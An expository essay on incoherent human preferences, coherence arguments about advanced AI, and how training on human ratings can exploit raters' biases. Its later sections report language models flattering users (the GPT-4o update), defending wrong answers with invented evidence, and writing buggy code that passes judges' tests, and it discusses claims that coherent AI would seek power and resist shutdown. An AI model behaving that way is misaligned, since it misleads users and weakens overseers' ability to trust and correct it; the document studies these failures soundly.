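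Economists face the same difficulty when they measure incoherence. A household's 26 baskets allow more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four baskets. Whether any contradiction exists can be checked quickly. But in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average amount a trader could extract is too hard to compute for large data sets.

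Arkes and colleagues conclude that coherence is the wrong general standard. They prefer ecological rationality, a standard by which a decision strategy is judged on how well it works in the environment where people use it. To apply it, a researcher identifies a person's goal, her available strategies and the relevant features of her environment, then works out which strategy best achieves the goal under which conditions.

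For example, someone choosing between two investments could compare them on the most important feature and look at the next one only if they tie. This rule ignores most of the information, and similar rules can produce cycles. Tversky's students seem to have used one of these when they ignored small differences in the odds and chose by the prize. Yet Özgür Şimşek analyzed 51 data sets and found that 90% to 97% of comparisons would meet conditions under which such a rule makes the same choice as a weighted sum of all the features. When people have to estimate the weights from a small sample, the simple rule can predict better than the weighted sum.

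People's choices can look incoherent when an observer describes their options too crudely. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. Adding an apple shouldn't change whether he prefers an apple to nothing, so Arkes and colleagues count this as a violation of consistency, though a sensible one. But he cares about not taking the last one, so his choices are consistent if we describe his options as "the last apple" and "one of two apples". The example therefore doesn't show that incoherence is useful.

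The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend biases in another way. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), they judge a mental strategy by the quality of the decisions it produces minus the value of the time and effort it takes. Suppose a woman's first guess at the price of a bet is $8 too high, and she loses a dollar for each dollar of error. Each round of thought halves her error but takes effort she values at $1.50. The first round saves her $4 and the second $2, but a third would save only $1, so she should stop after two rounds, with a price that is still $2 too high.

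This would explain why people who start from the prize adjust too little for the odds. It also predicts that they will think harder when errors cost more. If a trader makes the woman the same offer ten times, a third round of thought saves her $10 and is well worth $1.50. The rapid learning in the money pump experiments fits this prediction.

The weakness of this approach is that researchers seldom know how burdensome a person finds mental effort. If they assume a high enough burden, almost any bias looks like a good use of limited time. The explanation is convincing only when researchers measure the burden separately, or when it predicts a testable change in behaviour. It is also hard to apply to dominated health plans, since a few minutes' arithmetic would have saved many employees hundreds of dollars a year. Even when the approach explains why people are incoherent, they are no less incoherent.

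### When someone else designs the setting

All these defences rely on what usually happens. A shortcut may go wrong in only one choice out of 200 and cost $20 when it does, an average of 10 cents a choice. Someone who can pick which choices a person faces will offer her the one where it goes wrong every time, raising the average to $20 a choice.

The supermarket figure of 6% has the same limitation. Echenique and colleagues call their trader a fictional character, and nobody set the prices to exploit a particular household. Suppose the woman buying coffee and tea had bought the same two baskets but faced smaller price changes, with coffee at $1.55 and tea at $1.45 on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. She would have paid $7.65 each day, when the other basket cost $7.35. A trader could then have taken 60 cents of her $15.30, or about 4%. With the original prices he could take a third, although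 her purchases are the same. A small extractable sum can therefore mean that a person is nearly coherent, or only that prices changed little.

An opponent can also choose the size of the stakes. Changing the sums in the paired gambles raised the loss from $10 to $150. An opponent who also controls the wording can exploit inconsistencies that the budget tests don't measure.

People can protect themselves by ignoring strangers' offers, asking friends for advice or refusing to deal again with someone who has cheated them. These defences work best against a trader who has to come back for a second and third payment, as in the classic money pump. They are much less effective against a seller who needs only one decision from each customer and can test different wordings on thousands of people to find the one that sells most.

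## Whether capable agents must be coherent, and what humans show

Since sellers can profit from incoherence, an agent clever enough to notice its own seems to have good reason to remove it. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that advanced AI systems will therefore be coherent. In papers from 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that a system whose preferences don't fit a utility function has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, developed the argument further. One of his examples is an agent that pays someone a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back.

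People who accept the argument often go on to predict that such systems will seek power and resist attempts to shut them down. Bales splits it into three premises:

- A trader can lead any agent that violates one of the four axioms into a sure loss.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not be open to such losses. Bales uses the term for AI that is at least roughly comparable to humans in creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks.
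- Knowing that AGI will behave as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

If every violation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, and AGI is never exposed to one, then AGI will satisfy all the axioms. Their theorem implies that it will then behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects all three premises but thinks weaker versions may be true.

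### Axioms without a money pump

The first premise fails for continuity, since someone who violates it is open only to quasi-exploitation, such as paying a penny to remove a tiny risk. Bales doubts that AGI would avoid even this. An AI might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it. A swindler might promise it infinite value for £100. But the AI would have to consider whether he was lying, and whether the £100 could do more for the same cause elsewhere, so its unusual preference may not make it much easier to swindle. Theorists could also drop continuity, since some formal models do without it, though a model with fewer axioms rules out less behaviour.

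Completeness is a more serious problem. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that no theorem proves the claim Omohundro and Yudkowsky need, that an agent must maximise expected utility or be liable to make dominated choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences fit a utility function and doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does concern dominated choices, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

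Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

The woman who might swap a law post for a music post, and then swap back at slightly lower pay, has such a gap. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the law post, she therefore refuses the same post at lower pay and stays in music. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the worse-paid law post to the music post.

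Thornley also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it did. The agent would have turned down A and would now face a choice between B, which is worse than A, and C, which is worse than B. The rule forbids B, so the agent would have to take C. But by transitivity C is also worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that turning down A would leave it with only worse options, and it would have kept A.

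This affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

One of several objections in the discussion below Thornley's post is that an agent that follows the rule will eventually look as if it has complete preferences, since every option it turns down restricts its later choices. But this could take a very long time. An agent that once chose the egg over the album must afterwards refuse to swap the egg for a damaged album, but it can still accept or refuse the album with a few dollars added.

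Another objection is that real agents don't know which offers are coming. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it takes C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it has paid two pennies for something it could have had for free. The rule would prevent this loss only by making the agent keep C when it would rather pay for B. Thornley concedes that this case may give advanced systems a reason to have transitive preferences, though not complete ones.

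An agent can also make a dominated choice by passing up a free gain. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Suppose someone offers the woman the music post for her law post, and would then offer her the law post back with a raise. Under Wentworth's policy, she refuses the first swap because she doesn't strictly prefer the music post, so she never gets the raise. To avoid this, she has to consider where the offers could lead and aim for an outcome that no other reachable outcome beats. If she foresees the offers, she can do this without acting against her preferences, since any outcome open to her later was open at the start.

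Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works for his purpose, which is only to model how AGI behaves, but he doesn't argue the point. Thornley's position is stronger when the agent can foresee its offers and remember its choices. Such an agent could have several utility functions and prefer one option to another only when all of them rank it higher. It would be orderly and hard to exploit, but no single utility function would represent its preferences.

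### What immunity is worth

Bales accepts that there would be some pressure on AGI to become less exploitable, but he doubts that it would make AGI fully immune. The argument for this pressure is that developers will work hard to make AGI competent, customers and investors will favour the most capable systems, and AI will help to improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these efforts should also make AGI less exploitable.

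He points out that companies also face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In principle a trader could pump money out of the company. Competition hasn't ended majority voting, so presumably either this danger is small or the advantages of voting outweigh it.

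Immunity is useful only against someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and is able to. It doesn't protect against the more common ways of taking advantage of someone. A fraudster can lie to a perfectly coherent agent, an investor can know more about a stock than it does, and an army can threaten it.

Making a system immune to exploitation also takes effort that developers could put into other things, such as teaching it to reason better about finance. If the system distinguishes enough possible situations, exact expected utility calculations become impossible in practice, though it may be able to approximate them.

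An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to pass on its incoherent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor would have to lack one of these preferences. For example, the successor might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A, which the first AI would consider a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He has no figures for either, so this is a judgement about plausibility. He finds it more defensible to claim only that AGI will come closer to coherence than it otherwise would, mostly in situations that it often faces and where someone is likely to exploit it.

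### Two readings of the human case

Humans are the most capable general agents that evolution has produced, and they are exploitable. They do science and run governments, but they also choose health plans that cost more than an available alternative no matter how much care they use. Bales sets the threshold for AGI at roughly human ability, so humans are counterexamples to any claim that all agents at this level avoid exploitation.

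Bales also cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who reported in 2013 that many other animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans violate. But the starlings' choices depended on what they had been trained to expect, which suggests that animals aren't free of such effects. Still, intelligence might plausibly make coherence harder, because an agent that notices more differences between situations can have more preferences to keep consistent.

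The other reading is that humans are incoherent because they have had little pressure to be coherent. Few people meet a trader who profits by leading them through a cycle of trades. When experimenters did exploit people's preference reversals, some groups soon stopped reversing almost entirely. If such losses were common, people might be much more coherent than they are.

AI systems could face more of this pressure. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain an AI's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation more likely. The adversary could then search a private copy for inconsistencies before making any offer. The developer could run the same search first and train the system not to fall for offers that exploit what the search finds.

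The two readings are compatible because they concern different claims. The human case refutes the claim that an agent must be coherent to be highly capable. It leaves open the claim that pressure makes agents more coherent, which the money pump experiments support.

But the human case also suggests that pressure removes some inconsistencies more than others, because people learn from quick, visible losses but seldom notice when wording has influenced their choices. If AI systems learned only from losses they could detect, they might stop having cyclic preferences but remain susceptible to framing. A developer who deliberately tested for framing effects could reduce those too. Neither reading supports strong conclusions about agents far more capable than humans, since humans are one species with one history.

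### When any behaviour counts as coherent

Even if AGI did maximise expected utility, we might learn nothing from knowing that. Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent's preferences can be consistent even though these trades look like a preference cycle. It might prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3, in which case it got what it wanted for its three pennies.

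The same method works for any behaviour. We can give a utility of 1 to the exact history of actions that an agent performs and 0 to every other history, and the agent then maximises expected utility whatever it does. In 2018, Rohin Shah made this objection to the argument about AI. Richard Ngo agreed in a 2019 post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*.

This would make humans coherent as well, since the student whose preference reversal would let a trader take 150 points from him might value that sequence of trades. But if anything can count as an outcome, everything maximises expected utility, and the claim predicts nothing. Limiting outcomes to things like money and goods means the claim does rule out some behaviour, but humans are then a counterexample.

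Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah. By goal-directed behavior she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She claims there is a force towards such behavior, which is weaker than a guarantee, and acknowledges that the situations in which an incoherent agent would do worse may never arise.

The claim that a force pushes agents toward coherence is easier to reconcile with human behavior, but it doesn't by itself avoid Shah's objection. An agent that valued its exact sequence of swaps would have no reason to change. The force acts only on agents that care about something they can waste, such as money, time or materials. We therefore need to know something about an AI's goals to predict what it will do.

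Bales suggests two ways to learn about an AI system's goals. One is to study how developers train current systems, and the other is to argue that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. He gives the example of a utility function that adds one unit for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A system with this goal would probably have reason to gather resources and keep itself running. This prediction rests mostly on the goal being open-ended, and Bales thinks knowledge about goals may be more useful than the expected utility model.

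### A survey on intelligence and coherence

If intelligence made agents more coherent, we might expect to see this among existing agents. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances, who all had or were working towards a PhD. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. These six judged how well each one's behaviour could be explained as pursuing a single fixed utility function, and how far it avoided being a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour.

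More intelligent creatures, institutions and machine learning models tended to rank as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He infers that a superintelligent AI is less likely than many people fear to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly.

Sohl-Dickstein's survey measured opinions, and he describes it as a pilot study. The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. He says a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

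A less coherent agent isn't necessarily less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying an agent's capability by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% scores 30. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, therefore prefers to ask how much influence a system has on its environment. A comment on the post adds that AI develops very differently from humans and animals, so a pattern found among living things may not hold for AI.

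### Measurements on AI models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used measurements instead of opinions. They asked AI models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into a consistent part and a random part. Error-incoherence is the random part's share of the total error. The table shows an example in which the correct answer is 10.

| Four answers | Average | Consistent error (squared) | Random error (variance) | Error-incoherence |
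|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 8, 8, 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 7, 9, 11, 13 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The tests included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. The extra reasoning that harder questions take can't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. They didn't investigate the cause, and a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

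Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their consistent error shrank faster than their random error.

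Hägele and colleagues predict from this that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will usually fail in ways that serve no stable goal. The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 therefore counts as highly incoherent, even though it is almost never wrong. The measure would also rate a broken model as coherent if it gave the same answer to everything.

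Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in expected utility theory because it measures noise, not violations of the axioms. A model that chose the dominated combination every time it saw the paired gambles would have an error-incoherence of zero. The measurements are therefore weak evidence about whether more capable systems come closer to satisfying the axioms.

Inconsistent errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. In the middle row of the table, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 2 to 0.5, but the consistent error would stay at 4. Averaging is also impractical when a system acts in the world and can't undo what it has done.

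The tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched the tasks reasonably well. They worry that if developers train a system towards the wrong objective, consistent error will dominate as the system becomes more capable.

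## What happens when an optimiser is trained on human choices and ratings

Training a system on human judgements that are wrong in predictable ways can steer it towards the wrong objective. The system is an optimiser, a process that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, and people's choices or ratings supply the score. It can find patterns such as preference reversals by trial and error, whereas a trader who wants to profit from them has to know about them first.

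### A program that learned to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this on three simple tasks. In the first, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. The researchers made one square the target, and the program's goal was to get people to choose it as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so someone who always chose the same square would earn 25 cents whichever it was.

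They built and tested the program in three steps:

1. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards, using records of 484 people from an earlier experiment.
2. They trained a second network to steer the first. It assigned the rewards and scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. This took hundreds of thousands of training rounds, far too many to run with real people.
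3. They tried it on 157 new people online. After each choice, the first network updated its summary of the person's behaviour, and the second used the summary to assign the next rewards.

People chose the target square 70% of the time, although we might expect 50% because the two squares had equal rewards. Simulations suggest that the program worked mainly through timing. Once someone had settled on the target, the program used up the other square's rewards on turns when they chose the target. If they switched to the other square, the program briefly rewarded the target more often.

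In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one. The program could change only the order of the shapes. The 139 people who saw its order averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The program put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people made more mistakes, but spaced them out, since a cluster would probably have kept people alert.

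The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units and could invest any of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. The program played the partner, with the goal of earning as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, returning up to 75% after very small investments to encourage larger ones. Then it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more against 209 people than a partner that repaid at random. When the researchers changed the goal to equal earnings, the same method narrowed the gap between the players' earnings, so it can also be used cooperatively.

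Nobody programmed loss aversion, framing or any other named bias into either network. The first fitted whatever regularities the records contained. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) had proposed this approach because the usual models assume a particular way of learning. The second network found which regularities it could use. Some were specific to humans, since a program trained to steer a standard learning algorithm raised the target's share to only 58% against the model of human choice. Dezfouli and colleagues think the second network's strategies exploit something like generalised versions of the known biases, but they leave the comparison to future research.

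Being steered doesn't show that these people were incoherent, because the program exploited sensible habits. Repeating a choice that was recently rewarded is sensible when the odds are steady, and so is trusting a partner who has repaid well.

The stakes were also tiny, since participants received 40 cents plus a cent for each smiley face or unit. Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that the networks that predicted people's choices had only three to ten processing cells. Predicting which square someone will click is much easier than predicting which house they will buy. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a news release from his employer, the Australian research agency CSIRO (2021). People also differ in how easily a program can steer them. George, Iyer and colleagues classed 36% of people as resistant in *Attractor Inversion*, which used the same kinds of square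 and key-press tasks. The researchers could partly predict susceptibility from a person's earlier behaviour (a correlation of −0.60), which could help someone protect or target vulnerable people.

### Ratings as a score to raise

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

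| | Steering experiment | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Data from people | Choices between two squares | Choices between two answers |
| Model of the person | Predicts her next choice | Predicts which answer she will prefer |
| What the optimiser controls | When each square pays | The text of the answer |
| What raises its score | She chooses the target | The predicted rating goes up |

Chatbot developers want good answers and usually don't want to steer anyone. But raters can give the same score to an answer that is better and one that only looks better to them, so training rewards both. Occasional random errors by raters don't change which answer wins most comparisons, but a bias can, however many ratings the developers collect.

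Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify such a bias. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose that a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. In the usual formula for reward models, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

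odds after training = odds before × e^(pressure × score gap)

"Pressure" is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the results are:

| Pressure | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

At high pressure the model almost always agrees, even though raters preferred the correction in four out of ten comparisons. Choosing answers by their score has a similar effect without any further training. If a developer generates ten answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one, that answer will agree with the user 97% of the time, because at least one of the ten will almost certainly agree.

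Training only multiplies the existing odds of agreement, though, so a model that never agreed with the false belief would continue to correct it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing, which would be a penalty of 0.41 in the example. Someone still has to detect which answers agree with the user and measure the gap.

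### Flattery

Shapira and colleagues cite studies from 2022 onwards which found that language models agree with users' mistakes, and that this often gets worse after training on human preferences. Raters seem to be part of the cause. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters prefer flattering answers to correct ones at significant rates, and argues that no amount of preference data can solve this problem. More ratings with the same bias wouldn't help, but a separate correction such as the penalty might. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

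The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Because the changes were made together, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

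Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test had the same weakness as the training: if users like flattery, a test of what they like can't detect that a model has become too flattering. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the user results were good. It had no specific test for sycophancy then and said afterwards that it would add one.

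Users also rate an answer before they know whether its advice was good. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Gym members make a similar error when they sign up before they know how often they will go, but gyms don't adjust their contracts after every signature to attract more members, whereas training adjusts a model to earn higher ratings.

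### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters can also approve wrong answers because they don't have time to check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge the answers and programs, with a bonus for judging correctly. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

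| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training with the first score, the judges accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some of their programs contained errors but passed every test the judges wrote.

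The programming case shows how training can turn a reasonable shortcut into a weakness. In a pilot study, the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Checking programs this way works fairly well when those that pass simple tests are usually correct. But Wen and colleagues had trained the model to pass the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for the judges' approval, so passing them was no longer much evidence that the rest of the program was correct.

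These judges were short of time, which is different from having a bias like loss aversion. The models were also small and are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the result shows that an optimiser can exploit any error it can predict, whatever its psychological cause. More time might have helped the judges. However, one of the training scores came from people who rated answers without a time limit, and training on it still raised approval without making the answers much more accurate.

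### Persuasion by facts or by bias

Current language models can change people's minds without being trained on those people's responses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved their ratings than a chat about a neutral topic did.

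| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

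Whether this is exploitation depends on why people changed their minds. Someone who learns relevant facts and revises her opinion is doing what a coherent person should do. The AI models had instructions to provide information, and they wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, compared with 54 words in 95 seconds for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

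The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the effect of quantity. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is clearly a bias, and we can't tell from the data which explanations are right.

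These experiments show that AI can persuade people, but they are weak evidence that it does so through the patterns in prospect theory. They do suggest that if a developer trained a model to change minds, making more claims would raise its score, and accuracy would affect it much less.

The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and friends or doctors might be more persuasive than the humans in the study. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations with AI would make the effects last.

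### A training method modelled on prospect theory

Some researchers have built prospect theory into the training itself. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, where other methods need comparisons between pairs. Its formulas are:

- For a desirable answer: value = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))
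- For an undesirable answer: value = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own answers, which the method estimates in practice. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly it flattens. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value, which pushes r above z₀ for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones.

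With β at its usual setting of 0.1, a desirable answer at the reference point has a value of 0.50. Raising r by 20 brings the value to 0.88, but another 20 brings it only to 0.98. Each further gain adds less, as in prospect theory's value function.

The method leaves out much of the rest of the theory. It has no probability weighting, because people who judge an answer don't see the probabilities of all the answers the model might have given. It replaces the exponent of 0.88 with the S-shaped curve, which is easier to compute with. It also replaces the lambda of 2.25 with two adjustable weights, λ_D and λ_U. Both are normally set to 1, so by default there is no loss aversion.

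Ethayarajh and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Their method matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also changed parts of the formula to see which mattered. The table gives the percentage scores of one model with 7 billion parameters on school-level mathematics problems and difficult reasoning tasks.

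| Version | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable answers weigh twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable answers weigh twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the curve both helped. But doubling the weight of undesirable answers, the setting closest to human loss aversion, worsened both scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this weighting might suit tasks such as preventing abusive language, where avoiding bad answers matters more. Later papers treat the weights as practical settings. *SLIME* (2026), for example, describes them as a way to handle data with far more answers of one kind than the other.

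The method's success therefore doesn't show that people judge text as they judge gambles, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge the two differently. The ratings behind the table were also synthetic, so the curve must help for some reason other than matching a human rater's psychology. One explanation they give is that, because the curve is flat at its ends, answers that are very hard to fit have little effect on training, and some of those answers may be mislabelled.

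The method also does not correct raters' errors. If a rater approves an answer because it flatters her, the answer counts as desirable, and training makes similar answers more likely.

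## Human judgement as a yardstick and as evidence of what people want

Correcting a rater's errors requires deciding which of her ratings are errors, and that depends on what her judgement is used for. Developers can use it as a yardstick, so that a system does well when it answers as people do. They can also use it as evidence of what people want, and then the system should pursue those aims even where people pursue them badly.

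An investment program might learn from a woman who sells her winning shares too early and holds on to the losing ones. If her choices are the yardstick, the program should do the same with her money, but if they are evidence of what she wants, it should work out what she hoped to gain by trading and find a better way to get it.

### Three standards

AI researchers have long distinguished between building systems that behave as humans do and building systems that behave rationally. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, point out that these goals need different tests. Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a system can pass for a person, whereas a system behaves rationally if it acts to achieve the best expected outcome. We can add what people endorse after reflection as a third standard.

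The disease problem shows how the three can conflict. Suppose a system chooses between the sure and the risky programme twice, once with the outcomes described as lives saved and once as deaths.

| Choice when told of lives saved | Choice when told of deaths | Same preference under both wordings? | Matches the majority in 1981? | Would a person endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | Yes | First version only | If she favours caution |
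| Risky | Risky | Yes | Second version only | If she favours the gamble |
| Sure | Risky | No | Both versions | Only if she thinks the wording should matter |
| Risky | Sure | No | Neither version | Only if she thinks the wording should matter |

To satisfy invariance, a system must disagree with the majority on one of the two versions. The axioms give no basis for choosing between the first two rows, because a utility function can favour either programme. Reflection may not settle the choice either, because comparing the two versions doesn't show a person which answer to give up.

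"Matching people" can mean making the choice most people make or making each choice as often as people do. When the wording was about lives saved, 72% of the 1981 students chose the sure programme. A system that always chooses it under that wording agrees with most of the students but is more uniform than they were. A system that chooses it 72% of the time would better represent a group of survey respondents, but it would be a strange adviser for a health minister because it could give different answers to the same question.

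### How language models score

*The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which a model scored higher the closer its choices came to the rational norm. GPT-3.5 Turbo made budget decisions about risk, time, other people and food, and the researchers measured how well a utility function could fit its choices, much as the efficiency index does for shoppers. Its choices were mostly consistent and scored higher than people's. But its performance changed with how the researchers framed the questions, a weakness that a high score within one frame doesn't reveal.

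The preferences estimated from GPT's choices also varied much less than people's. This doesn't lower a consistency score, but it matters for advice. If thousands of people with different attitudes to risk let such a model invest for them, it could apply the same attitude with perfect consistency and still suit few of them.

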